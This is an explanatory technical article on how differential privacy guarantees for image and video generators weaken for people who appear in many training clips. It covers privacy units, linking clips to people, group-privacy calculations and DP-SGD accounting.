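# Differential privacy for people who recur in image and video training data

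## What differential privacy promises and how a generator is trained under it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one unit of its input. Developers can train image and video generators under it, so that the finished model would be much the same without any given picture or clip. Suppose a company trains a video generator with a privacy guarantee for each clip, using clips of a few seconds cut from longer footage, and a thousand of those clips show the same newsreader. The guarantee can hold and still give her little protection, because leaving out any one of her clips would hardly change the model, while leaving out all thousand might make it unable to draw her face.

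Cryptographers proposed DP in 2006. Over the next two years, the older method of removing names from a dataset and publishing the rest failed publicly more than once. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes two cases: the New York Times identified people in search logs released by AOL, and two researchers identified people in film ratings released by Netflix. DP limits what anyone can infer from the published result, whatever other data they hold. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) described it as a promise from the holder of the data to the person in it: "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting a study use your data.

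### The definition

Take a randomised procedure M, here the whole of training, which turns a dataset into a model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if they are identical except for one unit. M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come only from the randomness of the training run, because the datasets are fixed. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit holds in both directions. S can be any outcome, such as "the model draws this face when a user types this name". If that outcome has a 10% chance without the unit, its chance with the unit is at most about 11% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 27% at an epsilon of 1, ignoring delta. At an epsilon of 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the inequality no longer rules out a 100% chance.

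Delta is an allowance for exceptions, and it has to be very small. A procedure that publishes one training clip, picked at random from N, satisfies the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/N, yet it exposes somebody every time. Practitioners therefore keep delta below 1/N. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, gives 1/N^1.1 as an example, where N counts whichever kind of unit the guarantee protects. It calls an epsilon below 10 reasonable and an epsilon below 1 strong.

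A method can fail to meet the definition of differential privacy even when its designers believe it does. DPGEN, a 2022 method for private image generation, added randomness by sometimes replacing a training image with another image from the training set. Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* that this does not satisfy the definition for any epsilon. An output that contains a particular image has some chance of appearing if the image was in the data and no chance if it was not. Epsilon limits how many times larger the first probability can be than the second, and no multiple of zero can reach a positive number.

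What the definition protects depends on the meaning of "one unit". In the textbook setting, each row of the dataset holds one individual's data, so protecting a row protects a person. This stopped being true when researchers applied DP to neural networks. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), the source of the training method described below, defined neighbouring datasets as sets that differ in one image with its label. Research on image generation also adopted the image as the unit. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for private image synthesis under a definition in which neighbours differ by a single image. The inequality is the same as in the textbook setting, but under these definitions it protects an image rather than a person.

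The choice of what the definition adds or removes is called the privacy unit. Ponomareva and colleagues describe units that range from a single example, through everything one user contributed, to the records of an entire hospital. They also give an example similar to the newsreader's, in which a customer mentions the same bank account number in many chats with a banking assistant. Protecting each chat may not stop a model from memorising the number, and the same may be true of a face that appears in a thousand clips. A guarantee for one record, meaning one row of the training set, also extends to several records together, but in weakened form. This rule is called group privacy, and Abadi and colleagues mention inputs from the same individual as a case where it applies.

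The meaning of a quoted epsilon also depends on how a method defines neighbouring datasets. Under some definitions, neighbours differ by adding or removing one record, and under others by replacing one. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so at the same epsilon the guarantee under replacement is about twice as strong. Of the twelve methods that Gong and colleagues compared, three used replacement, eight used adding or removing, and one used both.

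### The guarantee as a limit on an attacker

Dong and colleagues state the definition in an equivalent form that is easier to judge, as a statistical test. An attacker receives the model and must decide whether the training set contained the record of an individual called Alice. The false-positive rate is how often the attacker answers "yes" when the record was absent, and the true-positive rate is how often the attacker answers "yes" when it was present. An attacker who ignores the model and answers "yes" at random 1% of the time has a rate of 1% on both. DP limits how far any attack can improve on random guessing. At a false-positive rate of α, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε · α + δ.

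With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, an attacker who tolerates 1% false positives can detect at most 2.7% of the records that were in the training data. By this measure, an epsilon of 10 hardly limits the attacker, because the formula's upper bound is far above 100% and the same inequality with the datasets swapped guarantees only that the attacker misses about one record in 22,000.

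That is the ceiling for the worst procedure that fits the two numbers, and the procedures in use protect records better. Training under DP normally adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, for which Dong and colleagues worked out the exact trade-off and expressed it with one number, μ. The attacker's task is as hard as telling from a single draw whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single release with Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 10 and a delta of one in 100,000 corresponds to a μ of about 2. The best possible attacker with 1% false positives then detects about 37% of the records. Dong and colleagues call a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, so an epsilon of 10, the upper end of the "reasonable" range, falls between borderline and basically non-private.

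This test assumes a powerful attacker. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, describes one who knows the exact distribution of outputs with and without the record. Abadi and colleagues allow the attacker to read all the model's parameters and control the rest of the training data. Few real attackers have these advantages, so actual leakage may be well below the limit that differential privacy guarantees.

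DP permits a model to learn any pattern that does not depend on a single unit. Su gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung cancer. Publishing it lets people guess something about a particular smoker, but this does not violate DP, because the study would have found the link without that smoker's data. The same reasoning applies to a face when the unit is a clip. If a thousand clips show what the newsreader looks like, no single clip is essential, so her appearance counts as a general pattern that the model may learn.

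### Post-processing and composition

Two properties make DP usable for something as complicated as a generator. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the private data, keeps the same guarantee. This holds because an attacker could do the same processing, and the original guarantee already limits how well an attacker can tell D from D′ by any method. A developer can therefore train one private generator and, as Ponomareva and colleagues note, draw unlimited samples from it without weakening the guarantee. Compressed copies of the model keep the guarantee too. The unit of protection also stays the same, so if the model has a clip-level guarantee, every video it makes has a clip-level guarantee.

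The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break. A filter that compares each generated clip with the training footage uses that footage again, so the original guarantee does not cover its decisions. Gong and colleagues found that many researchers made a similar mistake when measuring how useful synthetic images are. They trained classifiers on the synthetic images, then picked the best one by its accuracy on the real, sensitive test images, which violates DP because the choice depends on private data.

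Composition, the second property, governs repeated use of the same data. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons and deltas of each use add up, so 10,000 steps with an epsilon of 0.01 each give a total epsilon of 100, which is worthless as a guarantee. But a step that happens to reveal a little more tends to be offset by one that reveals a little less. A sharper theorem uses this to reduce the total epsilon to about 5.8, in exchange for a delta of one in 100,000. The total should include every use of the data, but published figures do not always do this. Dockhorn and colleagues, for example, left out the privacy loss from tuning their training settings, which they considered small.

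### How a diffusion model learns

Most current work on private image generation uses diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image or clip, at a level between faint and overwhelming. A neural network receives the noisy version and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and added noise. The gradient of that loss, a list with one number for each parameter, gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction.

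To generate an image, the network runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step until an image remains. Many large systems add and remove the noise in a compressed representation of the image and decode the result at the end.

This noise is part of the learning task and does not make the training data private, because the gradient still depends on the original picture. Ordinary training does not limit that dependence, so one unusual image can produce a very large gradient and have a lasting effect on the model.

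### One step of private training

DP-SGD, the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, puts a limit on it. The name stands for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, and the method changes the ordinary training step in two places, which are the third and fifth lines here:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N records enters with the same small probability, independently of the others, so that the batch has B records on average.
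2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed number C, the clipping norm, scale it down to length C. Leave shorter gradients alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B and adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

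With C equal to 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 is unchanged. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, for stability, but there clipping the batch average is enough. Private training has to clip before averaging, because the limit must apply to each record's gradient separately.

The record enters the proof through line 3. Dockhorn and colleagues compare a batch with the same batch plus one extra image. The shared terms cancel, leaving the extra image's clipped gradient divided by B. Its length is at most C/B, whatever the image shows. The noise is also divided by B, so its standard deviation is σC/B. The attacker is therefore looking for a shift of at most C/B in noise σ times that size, and the difficulty of detecting it depends only on σ. In the earlier test, this means μ is 1/σ for a single step. A noise multiplier of 4 gives a μ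 of 0.25, and an attacker with 1% false positives detects about 1.9% of the records that were in the batch.

The rest follows from the two properties above. The adjustment in line 6 is post-processing, since it uses only the noisy gradient, and so is any refinement of it, such as the Adam optimiser. Composition adds up the privacy loss across steps. Random sampling keeps the total down, because a given record is absent from most batches. Abadi and colleagues worked through a run of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 4, in which each record had a 1% chance of entering each batch. The best earlier theorem gave an epsilon of 9.34 at a delta of one in 100,000. Their own method, which tracks the privacy loss of Gaussian noise more closely, gave 1.26 for the same training. Their accounting assumes that records enter batches independently, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and cut it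 into batches. Dockhorn and colleagues sampled records independently, as the analysis requires.

The method's drawback is that it adds noise to every parameter. Dockhorn and colleagues trained a face generator with 1.8 million parameters, batches of 2,048 images and a clipping norm of 1. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise added to a model of this size has a total length of about 1,340, while the sum of the gradients can reach 2,048 only if every image's gradient points in the same direction. This is why they used large batches and networks far smaller than a non-private developer would use.

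They also got more out of each image by making up to 32 copies per step, each with different diffusion noise, instead of one. They averaged the loss over the copies before computing and clipping the gradient. The privacy guarantee stayed the same because the copies together still contribute one vector of length at most C. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 1, this cut the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score of how far generated images are from real ones, from 76.9 to 34.8.

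DP-SGD does not treat the newsreader's video clips jointly in this way. At a sampling rate of 1%, a batch contains on average ten of her thousand clips. DP-SGD clips the gradient from each one separately, so together the ten can move the sum by as much as 10C, while the noise is still scaled to C.

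## Deciding who is protected and counting their clips

To give the newsreader a privacy guarantee, a developer must first decide what counts as one unit of data, then identify the clips that belong to it. The unit can be as small as a single video frame or as large as every clip in which she appears or speaks.

### Units from a frame to a person

A frame-level guarantee limits how much the model can depend on any one frame. Video typically runs at about 25 frames a second and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so leaving one out changes very little. A passer-by who crosses the shot in two seconds appears in about 50 frames, so a guarantee for one of them gives that person little protection.

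A clip-level guarantee covers the passer-by if no other clip shows them. It hides anything found in only one clip, such as a remark or a letter on a desk, but not what many clips share, such as a face, a voice or a living room.

Copies weaken even the protection of a single event, because when two people upload the same footage, it becomes two sets of records. For *VoxCeleb2*, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube, Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) compared all of each speaker's voice recordings and deleted near-duplicates. The dataset that comes with *VidaForge* (2026) labels groups of duplicate clips, so a developer can keep one from each.

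A video-level guarantee treats all the clips cut from one source video as one unit. It covers someone who gave a single interview, even if the pipeline cut it into thirty clips. It is easy to set up because the pipeline already records where each clip came from. It does not cover a person who appears in several videos.

An account-level guarantee covers everything that one account uploaded. This suits a woman who films herself at home and posts the videos on one channel, since it hides her, her family and her kitchen together. It does little for a politician who appears on hundreds of channels.

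A person-level guarantee covers every clip in which a person appears or speaks. It is the only unit that covers the newsreader's clips on other people's channels as well as those from her own programme. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that it might also cover indirect appearances, such as a picture of someone's home. It is the hardest unit to build because no file record lists who is in the shot. Combining accounts would not produce it, since one account may show many people and the same person may appear on many accounts.

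### The uploader and the person filmed

Papers that offer a stronger guarantee than record-level usually call it "user-level", and most define the user as whoever contributed the data. For messages typed into a phone, the contributor is mostly the person at risk, but in video the two often differ. Xue, Hang and colleagues (2021, *Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions*) looked for popular YouTube channels such as BBC Earth to assemble HD-VILA-100M, a collection of about 100 million clips. For VoxCeleb2, Chung and colleagues searched YouTube for each celebrity's name plus the word "interview", so most of that footage probably came from broadcasters and fans.

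A developer could truthfully advertise user-level privacy for such data even if the newsreader's clips were spread over dozens of accounts and counted as dozens of separate units. A single account can also hold too much of the data. In *Face-to-Face*, Chu and Patel (2026) assembled 14,123 clips from one American talk show. If one account had uploaded them all, that account's data would be the whole dataset, and a model trained with a strong account-level guarantee could learn almost nothing from it.

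Ponomareva and colleagues consider privacy units smaller than an image unsuitable for image data, because a photograph taken in someone's kitchen can reveal things about the home even with the faces blurred. They accept the single image as a unit if each user contributed at most one. If users contributed more, they recommend a user-level guarantee and warn that "user" needs a careful definition. Defining the user as the image's creator is practical, but defining the user as anyone who appears in the image requires metadata that may be technically hard to get, raise privacy problems of its own, or be impossible to obtain.

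They generally advise using user-level or larger units wherever possible. A true person-level guarantee, they say, would need perfect labels of who is in each example, which is "essentially never the case in practice". They add that some methods support guarantees for several units at once. This may be the most useful suggestion for video, because the passer-by can rely on a strong clip-level guarantee and the newsreader on the weaker person-level one.

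### From long videos to clips

Video generators train on clips of a few seconds, so a pipeline has to cut up longer footage. Xue and colleagues started from 3.3 million YouTube videos and cut them to match the sentences in the subtitles. This produced 103 million clips averaging 13.4 seconds, or about 31 clips per video.

In *Panda-70M*, Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024) cut long videos from the same collection, 3.8 million by their count, into clips based on content. Their software splits a video wherever the shot changes, rejoins neighbouring pieces that look alike and removes redundant clips. This produced 70.8 million clips averaging 8.5 seconds, about 19 per video.

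The rule for cutting videos into clips affects how much a clip-level guarantee protects a person. Chen and colleagues tried three rules on the same 1,000 long videos. Clips averaged 11.8 seconds when cut by subtitles, 4.1 seconds when cut at every shot change, and 7.9 seconds with their own method. An hour of the newsreader becomes about 300 clips when cut by subtitles and almost 900 when cut at shot changes. Because the same footage then fills about three times as many units, the same clip-level epsilon protects her less.

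### How often people recur

Dockhorn and colleagues trained their face generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs distributed by MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. MMLAB's web page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person. A guarantee for one image therefore covers about a twentieth of the average person's images. MMLAB releases the identity labels only on request and for research, so a developer without them would have to run face recognition to group the images by person.

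Collections of people talking on video vary much more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) cut up 153,000 YouTube videos of conversations to make *SpeakerVid-5M*, a dataset for training virtual humans. *TalkCuts* (2025) covers talks, lectures and talk shows. *OmniHuman* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers scenes of one or two people, from cooking to sport. For *A Camera-Native Talking-Head Video Dataset for Various Computer Vision Tasks* (2026), people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform filmed themselves.

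| Source | Clips | People | Mean clips per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Camera-Native Talking-Head Video Dataset for Various Computer Vision Tasks* | 838 | 799 | 1.05 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 million | 80,000 | 12.5 |
| *TalkCuts* | 164,000 | over 10,000 | about 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.2 million | 83,000 | 63 |
| Chung and colleagues | 1,128,246 | 6,112 | 185 |

Datasets whose researchers recruited the participants themselves have about one clip per person. In VoxCeleb2, the average celebrity has many clips, drawn from 25 videos, so a video-level guarantee would cover only a small part of that person's footage. The figure of 63 clips per person for SpeakerVid-5M may be too low, because the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe links clips only within one source video. A guest who gave five interviews may therefore count as five people.

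The average number of clips per person is a poor guide to how many clips the most-recorded people have, and few dataset descriptions include the spread. An exception is the curated set of video calls used in *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features* (2025). Its 1,429 speakers have between 2 and 104 clips each, with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 24.

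Screen time is spread far more unevenly across people in broadcast television. In *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV*, Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020) ran face detection on one frame every three seconds from news programmes that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC aired between January 2010 and July 2019. They found 263 million faces, 47% of which belonged to 1,260 people who each had at least ten hours on screen. Of the 100 people with the most screen time, 85 were news presenters. The CNN presenter Anderson Cooper was on screen for 1,782 hours, enough to fill at least 750,000 clips of 8.5 seconds.

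### Linking one person's clips

The easiest way to link clips to a person is by account name, because it comes with the video, but the link can be unreliable. For *VoxBlink*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2023) looked for YouTube channels with a single face in the profile picture and kept only footage whose faces resembled it, which left 38,065 channels. Stricter checks then compared the faces and voices within each channel, screened out music and required at least five recordings per speaker, which left 18,381 speakers. In *VoxBlink2*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of 50 speakers by hand and estimated that the original VoxBlink labels were 72% accurate. A face classifier trained on the candidates' own footage raised accuracy to 92% in the new collection.

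Names in captions can also link images and clips to a person, but captions can name people who aren't shown and omit people who are. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, searched the image collection behind the Stable Diffusion generators for the names of people and art styles. On average, the person or style was present in only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned it. Some pictures captioned with the name of Tom Cruise's mother do not show her. The researchers removed the false matches by comparing each picture with up to ten reference images. This does not help when a caption omits the person's name, as in "a woman reads the news at a desk."

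Face clustering uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. Zhu and colleagues used the embedding from the frame where the face was clearest, and gave faces the same identity when the similarity between their embeddings exceeded 0.55.

Voice clustering applies the same idea to speech and can find people who are off camera. Zhang and colleagues used both voices and faces. They divided each soundtrack by speaker, matched the voices to moving lips, and then compared the faces under each speaker label. If a face fitted poorly with its own label and better with another, they moved it to that label.

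Finding one known person is easier than sorting everyone by identity. Chu and Patel needed to find the host of the talk show they studied. An annotator spent about five hours labelling voice samples and five minutes confirming faces. The voice classifier then reached an F1 score of about 98%, a measure that combines missed and false matches.

Accuracy falls as the number of people grows. In the VoxBlink2 experiments, Lin and colleagues gave a voice-recognition system one recording of each of 60 people, and it correctly identified 93% of their other recordings while wrongly matching 1% of strangers. With 6,000 people, it identified 66%. Using five recordings of each person raised accuracy to 98% for 60 people and 87% for 6,000. A face-recognition model's accuracy fell in much the same way. General training sets may show far more than 6,000 people, so results on small sets may overstate how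 well the method would work on them.

### What linking errors do

Suppose the software files the newsreader under five labels because her hair, her glasses and the studio changed over the years. Training then treats her as five people, and the guarantee promised for each label is weaker for her as a whole. A contribution bound caps how many clips of one person enter training. If the developer sets it at ten, up to fifty of her clips can get in.

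Ponomareva and colleagues discuss the same problem for a person with two accounts, whose effective epsilon might rise from 1 to 2. That increase is tolerable, but a person whose clips end up under dozens of labels keeps very little protection. The people who recur most are the most likely to be split this way, since a single clip can't be divided among labels. Speakers in VoxBlink2 have recordings that span 786 days on average. Even a search that finds 98% of the newsreader's 1,000 clips leaves 20 outside her unit.

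Mistakenly giving two people the same label mostly wastes data. If two newsreaders share a label and the cap is ten clips per label, ten clips remain where there could have been twenty. Both newsreaders keep some protection because the guarantee covers everything under the label. But if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a whole unit, taking out only one newsreader replaces the unit instead of removing it, so the epsilon for each newsreader is about twice the stated one.

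A strict similarity threshold tends to split one person into several identities, while a loose one tends to merge different people. Since splitting can invalidate the privacy guarantee and merging mainly reduces the usable data, a developer who puts privacy first should lean towards a loose threshold.

If the labels depend on the whole dataset, removing one woman's clips can make the software regroup other people's. The datasets with and without her clips then differ by more than one unit, so the proof no longer applies. Comparing each clip separately with a fixed set of reference faces avoids this.

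### Clips that show several people

Under a person-level unit, a clip of an interview belongs to both the host and the guest. Ponomareva and colleagues make the same point about emails. If each email belongs only to its sender, a person's secret may be unprotected when it also appears in emails they received. Assigning each email to everyone who sent or received it gives a fuller guarantee.

This can remove most of a dataset. Every clip that Chu and Patel collected shows the same host, so a cap of ten clips per person would shrink their dataset from 14,123 clips to ten, however many guests appear in it. The section on training covers algorithms that choose which clips to keep under such a cap, but they could not keep more than ten here.

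Some dataset builders avoid the problem by keeping only one person in each clip. The *TalkCuts* pipeline discards any clip with more than one person. Zhang and colleagues crop each speaker out of a shared frame and silence the other voices in the soundtrack, which turns one scene into two single-person records. Zhu and colleagues estimate that multi-person interactions make up under 3% of existing datasets of people. In news, however, Hong and colleagues found that the time with two or more faces on screen rose on all three channels they studied.

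A person can also be heard in a clip without being seen. SpeakerVid-5M includes examples that pair one person's voice with silent footage of someone else listening. Face clustering alone would assign such an example to the listener and miss the speaker.

### The objection that linking needs biometric data

To link each person's clips, a developer must compute a face or voice embedding for everyone in the data, including people who appear once and gain nothing from the linking. Anyone with the resulting index could use it to search for any of these people. Ponomareva and colleagues raise this concern about using facial recognition to cluster images.

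The objection is strongest for general collections such as Panda-70M, whose published pipeline splits and captions videos without identifying anyone. It is weaker for collections that show people talking, since their builders often compute embeddings anyway to label the speakers. In either case, a developer can delete the embeddings after clustering, because training needs only each clip's cluster number.

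A narrower search would also collect less data. Hong and colleagues used a commercial service that recognises celebrities, and trained their own classifiers for public figures it missed. A developer could link only well-known faces and use the account as the unit of privacy for everyone else. The software would still have to examine every face, but it would not need to keep data about people who match no one. This would protect well-known presenters across channels, and the account would protect a child who recurs on one family's channel. People who recur across many accounts without being famous, such as film extras, would not be protected across those accounts.

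### A toy dataset

Later sections use an invented dataset of 1,000,000 clips that show 100,000 people, with one person in each clip. The average is ten clips per person, close to the 12.5 in OmniHuman. Most people appear in fewer than ten clips, a minority appear in dozens or hundreds, and one newsreader appears in 1,000.

Her clips come from 50 videos, about 20 from each, and five accounts uploaded the videos. Under clip-, video-, account- and person-level guarantees, she therefore counts as 1,000, 50, five and one units, respectively.

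## Computing what a record-level guarantee is worth to one person

A clip-level guarantee still limits what a model can reveal about all 1,000 of the newsreader's clips together, but the limit weakens with each additional clip. A developer can use group privacy to calculate by how much, given the guarantee for one clip and the number of clips that show her.

### From one clip to k clips

The calculation is simplest when delta is zero. Let D₀ be the full dataset, in which she appears in k clips. Delete her clips one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on, until Dₖ contains none of them. Each dataset differs from the next by one clip, so the definition applies to every step:

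Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S]

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Substituting the second line into the first gives a factor of e^(2ε) between D₀ and D₂. After k steps the result is

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S]

The epsilon for k clips is k times the epsilon for one. An epsilon of 0.1 per clip becomes 1 for ten clips, which is still a strong guarantee. For 1,000 clips it becomes 100, and e^100 has 44 digits before the decimal point, so the inequality no longer gives a useful limit.

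When delta is above zero, each step also adds an allowance, and every earlier step multiplies it. Two steps give

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

After k steps, delta is multiplied by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε), which the usual form of the rule rounds up to k · e^(kε). A procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for one record therefore satisfies (kε, k · e^(kε) · δ)-DP for any k records, so epsilon grows in proportion to k while delta grows exponentially.

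The factor k is easy to leave out. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, acknowledged that his tutorial had omitted it in several places and noted that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace it. Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*, used a version of the rule to protect users who had each seen many adverts. They kept at most k examples per user and scaled up the guarantee for one example to cover all k. The section on training with the person as the unit returns to this approach.

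Privacy loss grows much more slowly with the number of uses of the data (composition) than with the number of clips in a group, because each use has fresh noise, whereas a single draw of noise has to mask all k clips at once.

### The toy dataset in numbers

The general rule must cover the worst procedure that fits a given epsilon and delta, but private training uses Gaussian noise, which allows a much sharper calculation. Dong and colleagues measure such a guarantee by μ, the distance between the two bell curves that the attacker must tell apart. They proved that a mechanism with parameter μ for one record has parameter kμ for k records, because each record can add at most μ to that distance.

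Two formulas turn this number back into familiar quantities. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and μ is the value for the whole group:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Suppose a developer trains a generator on the toy dataset with a μ of 0.5 per clip, which Dong and colleagues call reasonably private. Delta is one in a million, which for a million clips is 1/N, the largest value conventionally accepted. For a person in ten clips, μ is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Φ⁻¹(1%) is −2.33, adding 5 gives 2.67, and Φ(2.67) is 99.6%. The other rows are computed the same way.

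| Clips showing the person | μ for all of them | Epsilon at a delta of one in a million | Most members an attacker can detect at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.9 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 14 | 57% |
| 10 | 5 | 36 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 10 | 97 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 127,000 | over 99.99% |

The guarantee loses its value long before a person reaches the newsreader's 1,000 clips. On the scale of Dong and colleagues, it is borderline at two clips, basically non-private at six, and provides almost no protection at twelve. The average person in the toy dataset appears in ten clips, and so already gets almost no protection. A single source video contributes twenty clips of the newsreader. The difference between an epsilon of 97 and one of 127,000 has no practical meaning, because neither limits an attacker.

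Epsilon also grows faster than the number of clips here: it is 16 times as large for ten clips as for one, because delta stays fixed while the bell curves move apart. For large groups, epsilon is roughly μ²/2, so doubling the number of clips roughly quadruples it.

The same method works for a published figure, such as an epsilon of 1 at a delta of one in a million, which practitioners consider strong. The first formula gives a μ of about 0.24. For ten clips, μ rises to 2.4, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 13.5, and the best attacker with 1% false positives detects about half of the members. A stricter per-clip guarantee protects somewhat larger groups of clips, but it would have to be extremely strict to protect the newsreader. To give her a μ of 0.5 over 1,000 clips, the developer would need a μ of 0.0005 per clip. In a single release, that takes 1,000 times as much noise as a μ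 of 0.5 per clip.

The general rule gives no information in the same example. Starting from an epsilon of 2.25 and a delta of one in a million, ten clips have an epsilon of 22.5 and a delta of

10 · e^22.5 · 0.000001 ≈ 59,000

Delta is an amount of probability, so a delta above 1 rules out nothing. The rule already gives a delta of 4.4 for six clips. Vadhan's replacement factor lowers delta for ten clips to about 700, which is still far above 1.

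The same Gaussian guarantee corresponds to a curve of epsilons and deltas, so a more careful developer could start from a different pair, with an epsilon of about 6 and a delta below 10⁻³³. The rule then gives an epsilon of about 60 for ten clips, at a delta of one in a million. This guarantee is valid but much looser than the true value of 36, and it depends on calculating with extremely small numbers.

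### How one person's clips add up during training

DP-SGD protects a single clip by adding noise and by leaving the clip out of most batches, but a person with many clips loses most of both protections.

With a sampling rate of 1%, a passer-by who appears in one clip is absent from 99% of batches. The newsreader has ten clips in an average batch, and usually between four and 16. Only about one batch in 23,000 contains none of her clips, so random sampling does almost nothing to hide her.

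Her gradients also reinforce one another, because video clips of the same face at the same desk change the model in some of the same ways. The sum of ten clipped gradients has a length of about 3.2C if they point in unrelated directions and 10C if they point the same way, while the noise is σC in either case.

The run that Abadi and colleagues analysed used a noise multiplier of 4, so one step has a μ of 0.25 for a single clip in the batch. For ten clips with aligned gradients, μ is 2.5, and the best attacker could detect 57% of members at a 1% false positive rate from that step alone. Dong and colleagues show that the values of μ combine over many steps as the square root of the sum of their squares. If all 10,000 batches contained exactly ten of her clips, the total μ would be 250, which gives an epsilon of about 32,000 at a delta of one in 100,000. For one clip, the same run has an epsilon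 of 1.26.

### Exact accounting for a group

This estimate assumes ten clips in every batch, but the real number varies at random. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) shows how to account for this variation exactly. The method builds on a tool developed for training with correlated noise in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024).

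Ordinary accounting for DP-SGD treats each step as a choice between two bell curves, one for a batch without the record and one for a batch with it. Ganesh's version has a curve for each number of the person's clips that might enter the batch:

1. If each clip enters with probability q, the number of the person's clips in a batch follows the binomial distribution for k tries with probability q.
2. Without the person, the noisy sum follows a bell curve centred on 0. With the person, it follows a mixture of curves centred on 0, 1, 2 and so on, measured in units of the clipping norm, and the binomial distribution supplies their weights.
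3. Comparing the two distributions gives the privacy loss of a single step, which is the logarithm of how much likelier an output is under one than under the other.
4. Combining the losses of all the steps gives the distribution of the total loss, from which the developer can read the delta for any epsilon.

For one clip, this reduces to the standard calculation. For the newsreader, the first step gives a binomial distribution with a mean of ten. Fixed-size batches require a different distribution and twice the shift, because each of her clips added to a batch replaces someone else's.

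Ganesh tested the method on a common benchmark setting with 2,000 steps, a 1% sampling rate and a delta of one in a million. The exact epsilon for a group of k records stayed close to k times the epsilon for one record, even when it had reached about 50. The epsilon from the general rule grew exponentially over the same range. With a noise multiplier of 1, the software library TensorFlow Privacy, which used the general rule, returned an epsilon of infinity for groups of nine or more, because it needed a guarantee for one record at a delta too small to compute reliably. The 10⁻³³ in the toy example posed the same problem.

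Although epsilon grows almost linearly with the number of clips, multiplying the published epsilon by that number can understate the true value. Ganesh uses that product as a lower bound. For the run of Abadi and colleagues, multiplying 1.26 by 1,000 gives 1,260, far below the estimate of 32,000. Neither guarantee would protect anyone, but for groups of five or ten clips, the gap can determine whether a privacy claim is defensible. Google's open-source accounting library includes the exact method, so developers have little reason to multiply instead.

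All these figures are upper bounds on leakage, not measurements of it. The table gives the success of the best possible attack against the worst possible set of clips, and a real attacker may do much worse. To prove that the bound can be reached, Ganesh constructs a case in which all of the person's records have the same gradient at every step, and real footage is never that uniform. The attacker in this analysis also sees the model after every step, although a company normally publishes only the final one. Ganesh conjectures that hiding the intermediate models helps very little for networks of the usual kind, but nobody has proved this. An epsilon of 127,000 therefore means that the proof offers the newsreader no protection, but it does not show that the model will reproduce her. The next two sections describe the extraction and identification attacks that test for that.

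### What a clip-level guarantee still protects

The first row of the table applies to a person who appears in one clip. An attacker who tolerates a 1% false positive rate can detect at most 3.4% of such people, even with every other clip in the dataset. Deleting near-duplicates matters because a second copy of the footage moves the person to the second row.

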